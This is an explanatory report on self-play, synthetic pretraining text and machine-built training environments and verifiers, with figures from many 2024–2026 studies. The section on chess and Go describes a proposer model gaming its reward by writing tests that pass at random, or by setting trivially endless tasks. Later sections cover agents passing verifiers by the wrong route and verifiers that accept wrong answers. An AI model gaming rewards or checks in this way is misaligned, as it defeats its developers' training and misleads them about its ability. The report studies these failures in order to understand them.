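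Self-play also levels off on software tasks. In *SWE-growth*, Liang, Huang and colleagues (2026) had a 30B coding model from Alibaba make four attempts to repair each bug that another copy had introduced. In 79% of these groups of four, every attempt got the same result, nearly always failure. Self-play without help raised the score on SWE-Bench Pro from 27.7% to 29.1% after three stages of training. This gain is much smaller than the one Wei and colleagues found with the method that *SWE-growth* copied, perhaps because this model had already received more training and the tasks came from only 101 software issues.

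Liang and colleagues got further by adding a teacher. When the model failed every attempt at a task that the teacher could solve, the model learned from the teacher's solution before going back to reinforcement learning. The score rose to 31.7% and levelled off at 32.0%. Starting from 1,000 issues instead of 101 raised the peak to only 33.3%, and performance on a separate test of command-line work ended slightly lower.

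The default teacher scored 38.5%, so much of the gain is distillation. But in another experiment, the teacher was a weaker 9B model that solved 192 problems, compared with 195 for the untrained model on the same set. The trained model solved 208, including 25 that neither the teacher nor the untrained model had solved. The weaker teacher could help because it happened to be good at different things. A developer with the best model in the world could train it with a slightly worse one in the same way, though the better model might run out of things to learn fairly soon.

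In the production model, these results look like a falling yield, with each further round of self-play adding less useful data for the same compute. The experiments used models of 32B parameters or fewer, and the public record doesn't show whether frontier models hit the same ceilings. Absolute Zero's gains grew with model size and R-Zero's decline came later in larger models, so experiments on small models may understate how well self-play works. But many of these models had been through little or no reinforcement learning, and early gains are usually the easiest, so the results may also overstate how much self-play would add to a model that has already had a lot of it.

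### What carries over from chess and Go

AlphaZero's opponent could beat it only by playing better, but a proposer can earn its reward without setting useful tasks, as Wei and colleagues explain in an appendix. If the proposer can write the tests, it could write one that passes at random a quarter of the time. The solver would then fail most attempts whatever it did, and the proposer would get close to its maximum reward while the solver learned nothing. The proposer could also set ever longer multiplications, which stay at the right difficulty forever without teaching anything but multiplication.

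Wei and colleagues recommend keeping the proposer close to its original instructions, tying it to a large variety of real code, and stopping training before it discovers such strategies. In chess and Go, by contrast, more training brings both players closer to perfect play. This seriously limits turning compute into data, because a developer can't just run the proposer and solver for longer. A person or another model has to keep judging whether the tasks are good.

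Another difference is that the rules of chess contain everything there is to learn about the game. Wei and colleagues imagine a person who can learn only by typing programs into Python. The person could master the language but would never find out how people build large systems with it, because Python's rules don't contain that knowledge. SPICE and the software experiments get around this limit by using documents and repositories that people wrote. Nobody has to write the individual tasks, but the tasks can cover only what those sources contain.

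| Work | Are the rules fixed and known? | Cost of scoring an attempt | What the score misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chess | Yes | Almost nothing | Nothing |
| Formal proofs | Yes | Usually seconds of computing | Whether the theorem is worth proving |
| Software | Yes for the program, no for its users | Seconds or minutes of testing | Needs that no test covers |
| AI research | Only in part | Hours to weeks of experiments | Whether a result holds at larger scale |
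| Running a restaurant | No | Months of trading | Customers who leave later |

Code and mathematics share enough of AlphaZero's conditions for self-play to work, at least for a while. AI research shares fewer of them. AlphaZero played 44 million games to learn chess. The same number of one-hour experiments would take about 5,000 years on one machine, or a year on 5,000 machines. A large developer could run that many experiments if each fit on one machine, but not if each were a training run that occupied thousands of machines for weeks.

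Self-play has a further problem when a task involves people, because copies of a model may not behave like people. Wei and colleagues give the example of the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. The second player earns more by accepting any amount above zero, and two copies trained only against each other could settle on that strategy. Real people often reject offers they consider unfair. A model that had practised negotiation only against itself could therefore score well in training and still make offers that people would refuse.

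## Experiments with training on machine-written text

Self-play produces practice tasks, but pretraining needs enormous amounts of ordinary text. A developer that had run out of documents could continue pretraining if its models could write useful ones. But the best-known early experiments suggested that models trained on their own writing get worse.

### Model collapse

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues trained a series of language models, each on the output of the previous one (*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, 2024). The later models lost the rare cases in the original data and drifted towards degenerate text, a decline called model collapse.

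Chance alone can remove rare topics from machine-written training text. Suppose a model trains on 1,000 documents, two of them about beekeeping, and learns the proportions perfectly. It then writes 1,000 new documents, each with a 0.2% chance of being about beekeeping. On average it writes two about beekeeping, but 14% of the time it writes none. In that case, a model trained only on the new documents never sees the topic and can't bring it back.

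| Documents on the topic at the start, out of 1,000 | Chance it is gone after 1 round | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 14% | 54% | 71% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 21% | 42% |
| 20 | Almost none | 0.2% | 3% |

Common topics survive, so the text can look fine on average while the range of knowledge in it shrinks. Real models do worse than sampling error alone would cause, because they also learn the proportions of topics imperfectly. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) lists two sources of error besides sampling: a network may be unable to represent the data fully, and training may not find the best fit.

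Keeping the original documents in the training set largely solves the problem. Even if the first model writes nothing about beekeeping, two of the next model's 2,000 training documents are about it, and that model has a 63% chance of writing at least one more.

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) trained successive language models, with 9 million to 125 million parameters, on simple children's stories. When each model's stories replaced the previous training set, errors on unseen stories rose with each round. When the new stories were added to the old ones, errors stayed level or fell. Errors also rose, though more slowly, when the training set grew but contained only synthetic stories, so the larger set alone doesn't explain the difference.

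In a simple linear model, if each round of generated data replaces the previous data and adds one unit of error, 100 rounds add 100 units. If the new data is added to the old instead, each batch is a smaller part of the whole, so round *i* adds at most about 1/*i*² units and the total never exceeds 1.65. Accumulating data worked less well for a model that generates pictures of faces. Its errors still rose slowly, and it stopped producing details such as glasses.

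Later theory supports the idea that collapse depends less on the share of synthetic data than on whether training preserves the original information. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that, under standard statistical assumptions, models can avoid collapse even as the real share of accumulated data shrinks towards zero. It also constructs cases outside those assumptions in which models collapse very quickly. According to *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026), a model can train only on synthetic data without collapsing if that data comes from a stable source. Some of the dispute is about what "model collapse" means. *Position* (2025) counted at least eight definitions in 28 papers.

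Developers have no reason to throw away their human text, so model collapse is not much of an obstacle for them. But they need synthetic text that makes models better, which is much harder to produce than text that does no damage.

### Rephrasing existing documents

The most common method is to have a model rewrite a web page as, say, an encyclopedia article or a list of questions and answers. Most of the information comes from the page. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) compared instructions, models and source texts, and used the best combination to make FinePhrase, a public collection of 486 billion tokens.

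Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained over 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. A 7-billion-parameter model wrote the synthetic text. The best mixtures were about 30% rephrased text and 70% ordinary web text. Models trained on one third rephrased text, with a large enough data budget, reached the same error 5 to 10 times as fast as models trained on web text alone.

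Rephrased text on its own had no such advantage. Textbooks that the generator wrote mostly from memory did worse than web text when used alone, and in smaller experiments the best training mix often contained less than 5% of this textbook text. This suggests the web pages were a better source of information than the generator's memory.

DatologyAI's *BeyondWeb* (2025) helps to show what rephrasing adds. DatologyAI sells data curation, so it has an interest in the result, but some of its experiments are well controlled. It trained 1B models on 20 billion tokens each. Half was good web text, and the other half varied:

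| Other half of the training text | Average accuracy on 14 tests |
| --- | --- |
| The same web text again | 45.5% |
| Lower-quality web text | 45.6% |
| New web text of the same quality | 46.2% |
| Continuations written by a model | 46.2% |
| Summaries of the same text | 46.7% |
| Lower-quality web text, rephrased | 48.6% |
| The same web text, rephrased | 49.2% |
| DatologyAI's full method | 50.4% |

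Rephrasing text the model already had helped more than adding new text of the same quality. The rephrased text was probably easier to learn from, but the rephraser could also have added knowledge from its own, much larger training set. If added knowledge were the main reason, larger rephrasers should have done better. In DatologyAI's tests, the benefit of using a larger rephraser levelled off at about 3 billion parameters, and Kang and colleagues found that a 70B rephraser was no better than an 8B one. So for general knowledge and reasoning, the way the text is presented seems to matter more than any knowledge the rephraser adds.

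In DatologyAI's headline result, an 8B model trained on 40% synthetic text needed 23 billion tokens to match one trained on 180 billion tokens of web text. This result is harder to interpret because the synthetic text came from a better-filtered collection than the web text, so filtering probably accounts for part of the gain.

The rephraser's own knowledge clearly matters for code and mathematics. In *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) trained a 22B model on a mixture with 32% of its tokens from FinePhrase. The rephraser was SmolLM2, a 1.7B model trained with about ten times as much compute as the 22B model and on better code and maths text. The team measured how many bits each model needed to encode a byte of unseen text, where fewer is better. The average over 16 sources was 1.061 bits with web text alone,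 0.983 with the mixture and 0.972 for SmolLM2.

Computer code accounts for about a third of that improvement, while encyclopedia text barely improved. Much of the gain is therefore distillation from SmolLM2, which had learned from better data. The 22B model beat its rewriter on 10 of the 16 sources, but a model trained on web text alone already beat the rewriter on six. A model can surpass the rewriter it learns from, but this experiment gives only modest evidence about how much further rewriting can take it.

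### Expanding a few sources into many texts

Sometimes a developer has very little text on a subject and wants a model to learn all of it. Training on simple paraphrases of that text helps only slowly. Yang's (2026) Stanford doctoral thesis, *Continually Self-Improving AI*, describes EntiGraph, a method that gets more variety from the same source. A language model lists the people, places and ideas in a document, then writes about how they relate. If one passage describes a doctor who works at a mine and another describes the mine flooding, EntiGraph can produce a text about the doctor and the flood.

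Yang expanded a collection of articles from about 1 million tokens to 455 million and continued training an 8B model on the result. The model then answered 56.2% of questions about the articles correctly without access to them, up from 39.5% before the training. The original model scored 60.4% when a search system gave it the relevant passages.

GPT-4 Turbo, a much stronger model than the one being trained, wrote the synthetic text, so the gains could have come from its own knowledge rather than the articles. To check for this distillation, Yang repeated the experiment using an 8B model closely related to the one being trained to write the text. Accuracy was lower throughout, but it rose at the same rate as before when more synthetic text was added. Most of the information therefore seems to have come from the articles. A mathematical model of EntiGraph that fits the results predicts that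 accuracy will eventually plateau, because a source supports a limited number of connections.

This experiment is a useful test of Davidson's paradigm tax, the handicap AI would face in using a technique that only one or two documents describe. At EntiGraph's ratio, a 15,000-token research paper would become about 7 million tokens, a tiny fraction of the text used in a pretraining run. But Yang warns that the articles were fairly simple and that a model might invent false connections when working from a complex research paper. Answering questions about a technique is also easier than using it well in research.

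### Models that write their own pretraining text

The developer of the best model has no stronger model to write its training text, so it needs machine-written text that helps without one. In *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether this is possible. They pretrained a model on a fixed collection of documents and found pairs on related subjects, such as a research paper and code that implements it. They then trained the model to write the second document of each pair when given the first. The model wrote new documents based on the whole collection, and they trained a fresh model on the old and new text together.

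No stronger model wrote any of the text. A small outside model helped find the pairs, but only by measuring how similar documents were. The new information comes from relationships between documents, which ordinary pretraining mostly misses because it treats each document separately.

They compared the method with repeating the human text 20 times and with training on far more human text, using the same number of training tokens in each case. Repeating text up to four times is almost as good as having new text, but 20 times is well beyond that. The thesis added a 6B model:

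| | 3B model, 200 billion training tokens | 3B model, 1 trillion | 6B model, 1 trillion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human text available | 10 billion tokens | 50 billion | 50 billion |
| Synthetic text added | 75 billion tokens | 125 billion | 250 billion |
| Average accuracy with repetition | 47.7% | 55.4% | 58.3% |
| Gain from synthetic text | 2.3 points | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| Gain from far more human text | 5.5 points | 1.7 | 2.3 |
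| Share of that gain recovered | 42% | 48% | 58% |

Yang takes the last row as a sign that the method may work better for larger models, but the evidence is weak. On two of the six accuracy tests, the 6B model gained more from its own text than from the extra human text, which is probably noise. How well the models predicted unseen web text is a smoother measure, and on it the shares recovered were about 52%, 17% and 29%. Still, synthetic text beat repetition in all three experiments, so a model can improve on text written by a model no stronger than itself.

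Roberts and colleagues reached the same conclusion with a different method. They gave models with up to 3 billion parameters only 5 billion tokens of human text. For each model, they trained a rewriter of the same size on the same text, then taught it to follow instructions by showing it 1,000 documents rewritten by GLM-5.2, a much stronger model. Those examples totaled 7 million tokens, too few to pass on much knowledge.

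At every model size, training on a mixture of human text and rewrites beat the best result with human text alone. For the 3B model, the best share of rewrites rose from 13% with a small compute budget to 71% with one eight times as large. Rewrites helped with maths and code at every budget, but on question answering, human text alone was better until the budget allowed more than six passes through the human text.

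In *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From* (2026), a 0.5B model from Alibaba improved at reasoning, maths and code after training on text it had written with no source or instructions. On two of the reasoning tests, the gains levelled off after 20 to 30 passes through the text. The effect depended on the model. Because the text contained no outside information, the training probably strengthened skills the model already had.

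### Keeping only text that passes a check

A developer can also generate more text than it needs and discard the worst. The new information then comes from whatever checks the text. In the 6B experiment above, 6.5% of the synthetic documents contained factual errors, compared with 1.8% of the human ones. If a checker caught 80% of the documents with errors and wrongly rejected 5% of the others, the share of synthetic documents with errors would fall to about 1.4%, and the developer would lose only a tenth of its text.

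Filtering machine-written text works only if the checker has information the writer didn't use. A model can get such information by checking its work against a source document, a search engine or a calculation. A model that relies on memory may approve its own errors because it checks them against the same false information that produced them. If it also tends to reject unfamiliar claims, it will discard rare but true ones, and the filter will narrow the data in the same way as model collapse.

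*Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) describes SynPro, a system that uses checks on machine-written text to train the model that writes it. Whenever the main model stops improving, SynPro updates the writing model using three rewards: one for good writing, one for faithfulness to the source, and one for text that teaches the main model something it hasn't yet learned. The last reward serves the same purpose as matching tasks to a solver's ability in self-play.

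Selection can matter more than quantity, at least when a model already has most of the skill. Yang reports an experiment in which researchers took 59,000 questions with step-by-step solutions written by a Gemini model, selected 1,000 for quality, difficulty and variety, and trained a 32B model on them. The model's score on a competition mathematics test rose from 26.7% to 50%, and training on all 59,000 gave no substantial further gain. About half of the answers in the smaller set were wrong, so the model apparently learned how to reason at length more than it learned the answers. However, this was distillation, because the model that wrote the solutions was stronger than the one trained on them.

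### Quantity, quality and coverage at larger scale

These experiments give developers a good way to stretch limited text, and rephrasing can improve the text's quality by making the content easier to learn. The evidence on quality comes mostly from text that is well below the best human writing, such as ordinary web pages. Roberts and colleagues found that rewriting helped less when they started from a different, stronger web collection. None of these experiments shows that a model can write better pretraining text than the best human experts could.

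Coverage is the hardest to improve. EntiGraph can connect facts from different passages, but it can't supply a fact that none of them contains or implies. The limit is stricter in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (2026), where a model starts from random weights and sees no human text. A generator writes programs, a computer runs them, and the model learns to predict their output. The model's predictions of real-world data improved steadily with compute, and it learned to pick up new patterns from examples. This training can teach general structure but not facts about the world, because the programs contain none.

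Studies disagree about whether larger models benefit more from synthetic text. Kang and colleagues found that larger models coped less well with a high share of it, while Roberts and colleagues found that the best share rose with compute. The two studies measured different things, because only Roberts and colleagues counted the compute used to generate the text. In their 22B experiment, the rewriter stayed small while the model being trained grew, so rewriting took up less of the compute budget. In their experiments with scarce text, a bigger budget also meant repeating the human text more, which made rewrites more attractive. An earlier study had projected that paraphrasing would stop helping above 7 billion parameters, but the 22B model still gained from it.

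Even the largest of these experiments are small by frontier standards. The 22B model used 10^22 operations, about a sixtieth of what the 70B model in the earlier cost example would need. The longest runs used 1 trillion tokens, compared with 28.5 trillion for GLM-5. Kang and colleagues say their trends still need testing above 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens. Developers already use synthetic text at that scale, and *BeyondWeb* lists Kimi K2, Grok and GPT-5 among the models whose developers report using or benefiting from it. But the developers haven't published comparisons showing how much it adds or how much of the benefit comes from using stronger models to write the text.

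A software intelligence explosion would also need repeated rounds, with each improved model writing training text for the next. Gerstgrasser and colleagues ran up to ten rounds, but they used language models of at most 125 million parameters and didn't try to make the text better than the original. The 3B, 6B and 22B experiments each tested a single round, so they can't show whether a second round would add as much as the first, or whether the model would already have learned most of what its documents imply.

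## Experiments in which models build training environments

A model can learn a lot from machine-written text, but it also has to train in RL environments to become a useful agent. An environment's tools, data, tasks and verifier are all computer files, so a model that programs well can try to write them.

The software self-play experiments used repositories that people had written. Other systems build the environment itself, starting from a short description of a job or screenshots of a website.

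### From a short description to a scored task

In *AutoGym*, Noronha, Ravikumar and Lin (2026) describe a system of this kind that they built at Amazon. A person gives it a subject area and a list of tools that the agent will have. In their main example, the subject is purchasing at a manufacturing company, and the three tools list the available tables, show a table's columns, and run code on the data.

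A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the experiments, first invents a company that makes precision components and has 200 suppliers in 14 countries. It also invents the user, a manager who buys metal parts. Before writing the question or any data, the model plans the solution: select this quarter's deliveries from metal suppliers in the Asia-Pacific region, calculate the share that arrived on time, look up the company's target, and compare the two.

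If a model writes the question before the data, the data may contain no answer or support several. Planning the solution first avoids this common problem.

The model then writes the request as a busy manager might put it. The manager suspects that a report on the Asia-Pacific suppliers was wrong and asks, "Can you check whether they're actually hitting the mark this quarter?" The request leaves out the target, the measure and the restriction to metal suppliers. The system checks that the agent can find these details in the environment. The omissions make the task harder, but they can also make it ambiguous. A sensible assistant might include every supplier in the region, and the verifier would mark that wrong.

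The next component is the data, a table of 800 deliveries and a table of 200 company policies. The model adds traps. Eight deliveries come from suppliers that moved to another region during the quarter, and 12 carry an out-of-date product label. One policy sets a target of 85% for a different measure. The delivery table also shows only 50 rows at a time, but the answer depends on 96.

The system gets the answer key by running the planned solution on the finished tables. Of the 96 deliveries, 78 (81.25%) arrived on time, so the suppliers are missing the 90% target. The verifier accepts an answer if its rate is within one percentage point of 81.25% and its target and conclusion are correct.

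These three checks aren't enough, because an agent can get the right answer in the wrong way. For example, if it counts the eight deliveries from suppliers that changed region, and six or seven of them arrived on time, it would get 80.8% or 81.7%, which is close enough to pass. The verifier therefore also checks which records the agent used and how it found the target.

The system separately checks each task for missing information and for other defensible answers, and repairs or discards tasks that fail. A model then attempts each remaining task eight times, which shows whether the task is trivial or too hard. The system makes the next batch harder on a particular skill if the model scores above 80% on tasks that need it, and easier if the model scores below 30%.

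### Removing broken tasks

Noronha and colleagues used the system to write 350 office tasks involving documents, spreadsheets and contacts. After three rounds of repair, they kept 280. The share of tasks that were hard for Claude Opus 4.6, meaning that its average score was below 0.3, fell from 57% before the repairs to 39% afterwards.

The number of easy tasks rose from about 105 to 143, even though the total fell by 70. This means at least about 40 tasks had looked harder than they were because they were broken. A developer that picked the tasks its model failed most often would have picked many broken ones.

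A shopping website generated by a language model might list a product at $49 but show it at $59 on the product's own page, or have an "Add to cart" button that doesn't work. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, had a language model generate 500 websites, which had an average of 12.4 defects each. They searched for a sequence of actions that would complete each task on these websites, and found one for only 48.6% of the tasks.

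The repair system combines fixed rules with four copies of GPT-4, which check the layout, the content, consistency between pages, and whether an agent can complete each task. After three rounds of repair, an agent could complete 90.7% of the tasks, and the final figure was 94.8%. Fixed rules alone reached 53.2%, and a single GPT-4 checker reached 70.4%. A fixed rule can detect a dead link, but finding a missing step in a workflow usually requires following the task from start to finish.

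The repairs also made the environments better for training. Zhang and colleagues trained an agent with fewer than 10 million parameters on the repaired sites, and it completed 58.7% of tasks on synthetic sites it hadn't seen. Without the checker that tests whether tasks are possible, the share of training tasks that were possible fell from 94.8% to 75.6%, and the agent's success rate fell to 38.5%.

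### What the environments cost

Environments like these are cheap to build. *ClawEnvKit* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) generated 1,040 of them for $80 in model fees, or about 8 cents each. Its tasks are for personal assistants such as OpenClaw, which handle email, calendars and other online services.

The system first breaks a request into actions, objects and constraints. A model then writes the task, the starting data and the scoring rules, and a validator checks that every item from the request appears in the result. If a task fails, the system tries up to three more times before discarding it. The environments share 15 simulated services, which probably helps keep the price low, because the model doesn't have to write a new email service for every email task.

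In *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites*, Chae, Park and Ritter (2026) had GPT-5.2 copy real websites from screenshots. The model wrote the code and database for each site, used the site through a browser to find bugs, and fixed them. It also wrote tasks, each with a program that works out the answer from the database. One task is to find the cheapest apartment in Columbus, Ohio. Its program searches the listings, sorts them by price, and stores the first result as the correct answer.

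| System | What it makes | Model fees | Time | Yield |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Li and colleagues | Tasks using shared simulated services | About 8 cents a task | About 1 minute a task | 1,040 environments |
| Chae and colleagues | Copies of websites, with about 50 tasks each | $3.60 a site, or 7 cents a task | 84 minutes a site | 39 of 136 sites failed |
| Noronha and colleagues | Office tasks, each with its own data | $2 to $8 a task | 16 minutes a task | 80% to 85% of tasks kept |

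The fees don't include the cost of human work. At Amazon, human inspectors checked every office task that the system kept. Four graduate students checked a sample of the tasks on the copied websites. They judged that an agent could carry out 90% of the sampled tasks as described, but that the verifier was right only 76% of the time.

Noronha and colleagues estimate that an expert-built task costs $500 to $1,000. On their figures, $100,000 would buy 100 to 200 expert-built tasks or 12,500 to 50,000 machine-built ones. A machine-built task could therefore teach a model far less than an expert-built one and still be better value, but only if the thousands of extra tasks teach different things. None of these studies tests this by training two copies of a model on the same budget, one with human-built tasks and one with machine-built ones.

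### Gains on tests that people built

A model could improve in synthetic environments by learning their quirks, so tests that people built separately provide better evidence. Chae and colleagues trained two small models on 97 of the copied websites, leaving out any site that appeared in their tests. The models attempted the tasks, and training used only the attempts that passed the verifier. GPT-5.2, which was far stronger than either model, chose the tasks, so some of its ability could have reached them that way, but they didn't imitate its solutions.

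Tang, Huang and colleagues (2026) came closer to bootstrapping in *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated*. They used one copy of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B model to simulate the whole environment while another copy learned. The first copy wrote each task, played the user, made up the tools' replies and scored the attempt.

The tools in this experiment were descriptions with no working software behind them. If the agent asked a weather service for a forecast, the simulator wrote a plausible one. Tang and colleagues argue that the forecast doesn't have to be true, because the agent is learning to choose the right tool, give it the right city and date, and use the reply consistently.

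| Builder | Learner | Human-built test | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | Qwen3-4B | WebArena-Lite (websites) | 7.9% | 13.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | Llama 3.2 3B | WebArena-Lite | 3.0% | 12.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | Qwen3-4B | Mind2Web-Online (live websites) | 13.2% | 20.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | Llama 3.2 3B | Mind2Web-Online | 11.4% | 24.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B | BFCL, multi-turn (tool use) | 39.9% | 46.4% |
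| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B | τ²-bench, retail (customer service) | 43.0% | 45.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B | τ²-bench, airline | 24.0% | 26.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B | τ²-bench, telecom | 15.8% | 17.5% |

The website gains are large for such small models, but they start from a low base. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, scored 31.5% on WebArena-Lite without this training. The improvement on BFCL is about 50 more tasks out of 800. On τ²-bench, the agent solved only one to three more tasks in each category, which could easily be chance.

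A model can learn from a copy of itself here because the simulator has information that the agent lacks, namely the user's goal and which tools the task should require. Similarly, the proposer in SPICE had access to the document that held the answer. When Tang and colleagues hid the user's goal from the simulator, the agent's final score on BFCL fell from 46.4% to 43.0%.

Tang and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B in environments built by stronger commercial models. One set raised the BFCL score to 44.5%, slightly below the score with self-simulated environments, and another left it unchanged. With a smaller 4B learner, the better of those two sets beat their own method. The researchers had an interest in the outcome, but the comparison suggests that stronger models don't always build better training environments. Adjusting an environment's difficulty to the learner may partly make up for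 a weaker builder.

The self-simulated tasks usually needed only one to three tool calls. As a verifier, Qwen3-8B agreed with a rule-based scorer on 87% of 410 test attempts. Tang and colleagues warn that a model of this size may be unable to invent or score tasks that involve many tools and long conversations.

### What developers have disclosed

Some developers of much larger models also train them in machine-built environments. In its technical report on DeepSeek-V3.2 (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek describes an agent that built 1,827 environments containing 4,417 tasks. The agent collected data on a subject such as travel planning, wrote tools for using the data, and wrote a task with a solution and a verifier. It made the task harder in steps, adding tools when the existing ones weren't enough. DeepSeek kept only tasks that its model solved at least once in 100 attempts.

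The tasks were hard even for frontier models at the time. On a sample of 50, the best closed model succeeded 62% of the time and an earlier DeepSeek model 12%. Reinforcement learning on the synthetic tasks improved DeepSeek-V3.2's results on three outside tests of tool use, including τ²-bench, while training only on coding and search tasks did not. The model therefore seems to have learned skills from the machine-built environments that the company's other training tasks didn't cover.

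Tasks in synthetic environments were also a small part of the training, at about 5% of the roughly 85,000 agent tasks DeepSeek lists. Most of the others used real code repositories or real search tools, although a model had written many of the search questions. Moonshot, another Chinese developer, reported a different mix for Kimi K2 (2025). It collected more than 3,000 real tools, generated over 20,000 synthetic ones, and simulated agents using them. These counts show that developers find machine-built environments useful, but not how much worse the models would be without them.

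### Whether more environments keep helping

Chae and colleagues trained models on different numbers of copied websites. Scores on both human-built tests generally rose with the number of sites, with no clear sign of levelling off at 97. But these models started with low scores, and a frontier model that already uses ordinary websites well would probably learn less from each new copy.

In the self-simulated experiment, the difficulty setting reached its maximum about halfway through training. The agent kept improving after that, but making the tasks harder would have required a new design. When Tang and colleagues raised the limit on conversation length in another run, the final BFCL score was about two points lower than with their usual limit. They think neither the agent nor the simulator could handle the longer tasks reliably.

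The *AutoGym* results are more encouraging for a developer with the best model in the world. They show that a model can write hard tasks for a stronger model if it starts from the solution. Sonnet 4.6 is weaker than Opus 4.6, but it wrote office tasks that Opus often failed, because it planned each solution before hiding the information that Opus would have to find.

Making tasks harder isn't the same as making them more useful for training, however. Noronha and colleagues compared two settings of their system:

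| Office tasks | Hard for Opus 4.6 | Medium | Easy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human experts | 21.5% | 12.4% | 66.1% |
| *AutoGym*, easier setting | 10.0% | 34.7% | 55.3% |
| *AutoGym*, harder setting | 39.0% | 10.0% | 51.0% |

The harder setting produced about four times as many hard tasks but fewer than a third as many medium ones. A model learns most from tasks it sometimes solves, so the easier setting may have produced the better training set for Opus.

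Noronha and colleagues didn't train Opus on either set, but they trained an 8B model on 600 other tasks, which the system had written to correct failures to follow instructions. The model's reward rose over 500 training steps, so it was learning something from the tasks. They don't report whether the model also improved on human-built tests.

### Writing the software and choosing what to teach

A model can build an environment very cheaply when it has something to copy. In *Automatic Generation of High-Performance RL Environments*, Karten, Appapogu and Jin (2026) had coding agents rewrite existing simulators to run faster. One was a Pokémon battle simulator with over 100,000 lines of code. The original ran 681 steps a second during training, and the new version ran 15.2 million. The model fees for this rewrite were about $6, estimated from part of the work. The other four environments cost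 between 5 cents and $5 each.

Slow simulators can take up 50% to 90% of the time in a reinforcement learning run, so rewriting them can save a lot of computing. In the production model, this raises the yield because the same amount of compute provides more practice. But the speed-up varies greatly. A rewritten Game Boy emulator was only 1.5 times as fast in training, and a rewritten simulator of a running robot only matched a version that Google engineers had already optimised.

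The coding agent could check its work because it had the original simulator to compare with. It tested individual parts, then combinations of parts, and then whole games. Karten and colleagues also trained players in each version and moved them to the other, where they performed about equally well.

People still had to write the prompts and decide how to test the new code. Their choices mattered most for the running robot. When the agent could compare only complete runs, it couldn't tell which part was causing the errors, so it failed to produce a working version in 42 attempts. With tests for each part, it succeeded in five attempts.

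An environment is harder to check when there is no original to compare it with. Karten and colleagues also built a simulator for a Pokémon card game from rules they found on the web. An early version used rules from a different card game, and they caught the error because they could check the code against the published rules. There is no comparable rulebook for deciding which tasks would make a model a better AI researcher.

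The usual measures of environment quality don't show whether a model would learn anything valuable from the tasks. Li and colleagues used a language model to rate their assistant tasks, which scored slightly higher than human-written ones for clarity and for how well the task, tools and scoring fitted together. They note that part of the difference in fit arose because the rater couldn't see inside the human-written scoring programs.

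The scores on those tasks give some reason for doubt. GPT-5-nano, a small, cheap model, averaged 54.9%, compared with 52.4% for Opus 4.6. Opus lost more points for breaking safety rules, but the two models completed almost the same share of the work. Before training on such tasks, a developer would want to know why a much stronger model did no better. The office tasks separated models more clearly. In the harder set, 61% of tasks were easy or medium for Opus, compared with 30% for the weaker gpt-oss-120b.

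*Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, reaches a similar conclusion. It finds that researchers have good methods for checking whether an environment works correctly, but have done much less to measure whether environments are varied, complex and realistic enough.

In most of these experiments, people made the main decisions about what the models should practise, and the models filled in the details. Chae and colleagues took their websites from existing collections. Tang and colleagues used descriptions of real web services, and the Amazon team based its categories of reasoning on a survey of tasks from different fields.

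Noronha and colleagues did automate part of the choice. Their system analysed failed attempts by gpt-oss-120b and found that the model often made mistakes with dates, schedules and time zones. The system then wrote 100 tasks on these topics and kept 92. About 41% of these were hard or medium for gpt-oss-120b, compared with 11% for Opus.

This method can direct practice towards a known kind of mistake, but only if the developer already has tasks that reveal it. For example, if none of the tasks require a model to choose between research projects, the model's poor judgement about projects would produce no failed attempts to analyse, and the system would never write tasks to improve it.

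## Measured flaws in machine-built environments and verifiers

A training environment that costs 8 cents is a bargain only if its verifier rewards the right attempts. Rejecting correct work wastes compute, but accepting wrong work does more harm because training then makes the wrong behaviour more common. The training software can't distinguish an accepted wrong answer from a real success, and *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) calls such an answer a silent false positive.

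### Why a small error rate matters more in training

A modest verifier error rate does limited harm in a test. Suppose a model gets 2% of its attempts right, and the verifier accepts those and also 5% of the wrong ones. The model scores 6.9% instead of 2%. That is misleading, but another model's score rises by nearly as much, so the better model still scores higher.

Training uses the same scores to decide which attempts the model should repeat. Out of 1,000 attempts, the verifier rewards 20 right ones and 49 wrong ones, so 71% of the rewarded attempts are wrong. If *p* is the share of attempts that are right and *f* is the share of wrong attempts that the verifier accepts,

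wrong share of rewarded attempts = *f*(1 − *p*) ÷ (*p* + *f*(1 − *p*))

| Attempts that are right | Verifier accepts 1% of wrong attempts | 5% | 20% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 1% | 4.8% | 17% |
| 10% | 8% | 31% | 64% |
| 2% | 33% | 71% | 91% |

Verifier errors do the most harm on the hardest tasks, which a developer needs to take a model past the human level. When only one attempt in 1,000 is correct, the verifier must accept fewer than about one in 1,000 wrong attempts for most rewards to go to correct attempts.

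A common way of choosing tasks can make this worse. DeepSeek kept only machine-built tasks that its model solved at least once in 100 attempts, which should remove impossible ones. But if a verifier accepted 5% of wrong attempts at random, 99.4% of impossible tasks would pass this filter. Even at 0.1%, almost a tenth would pass.

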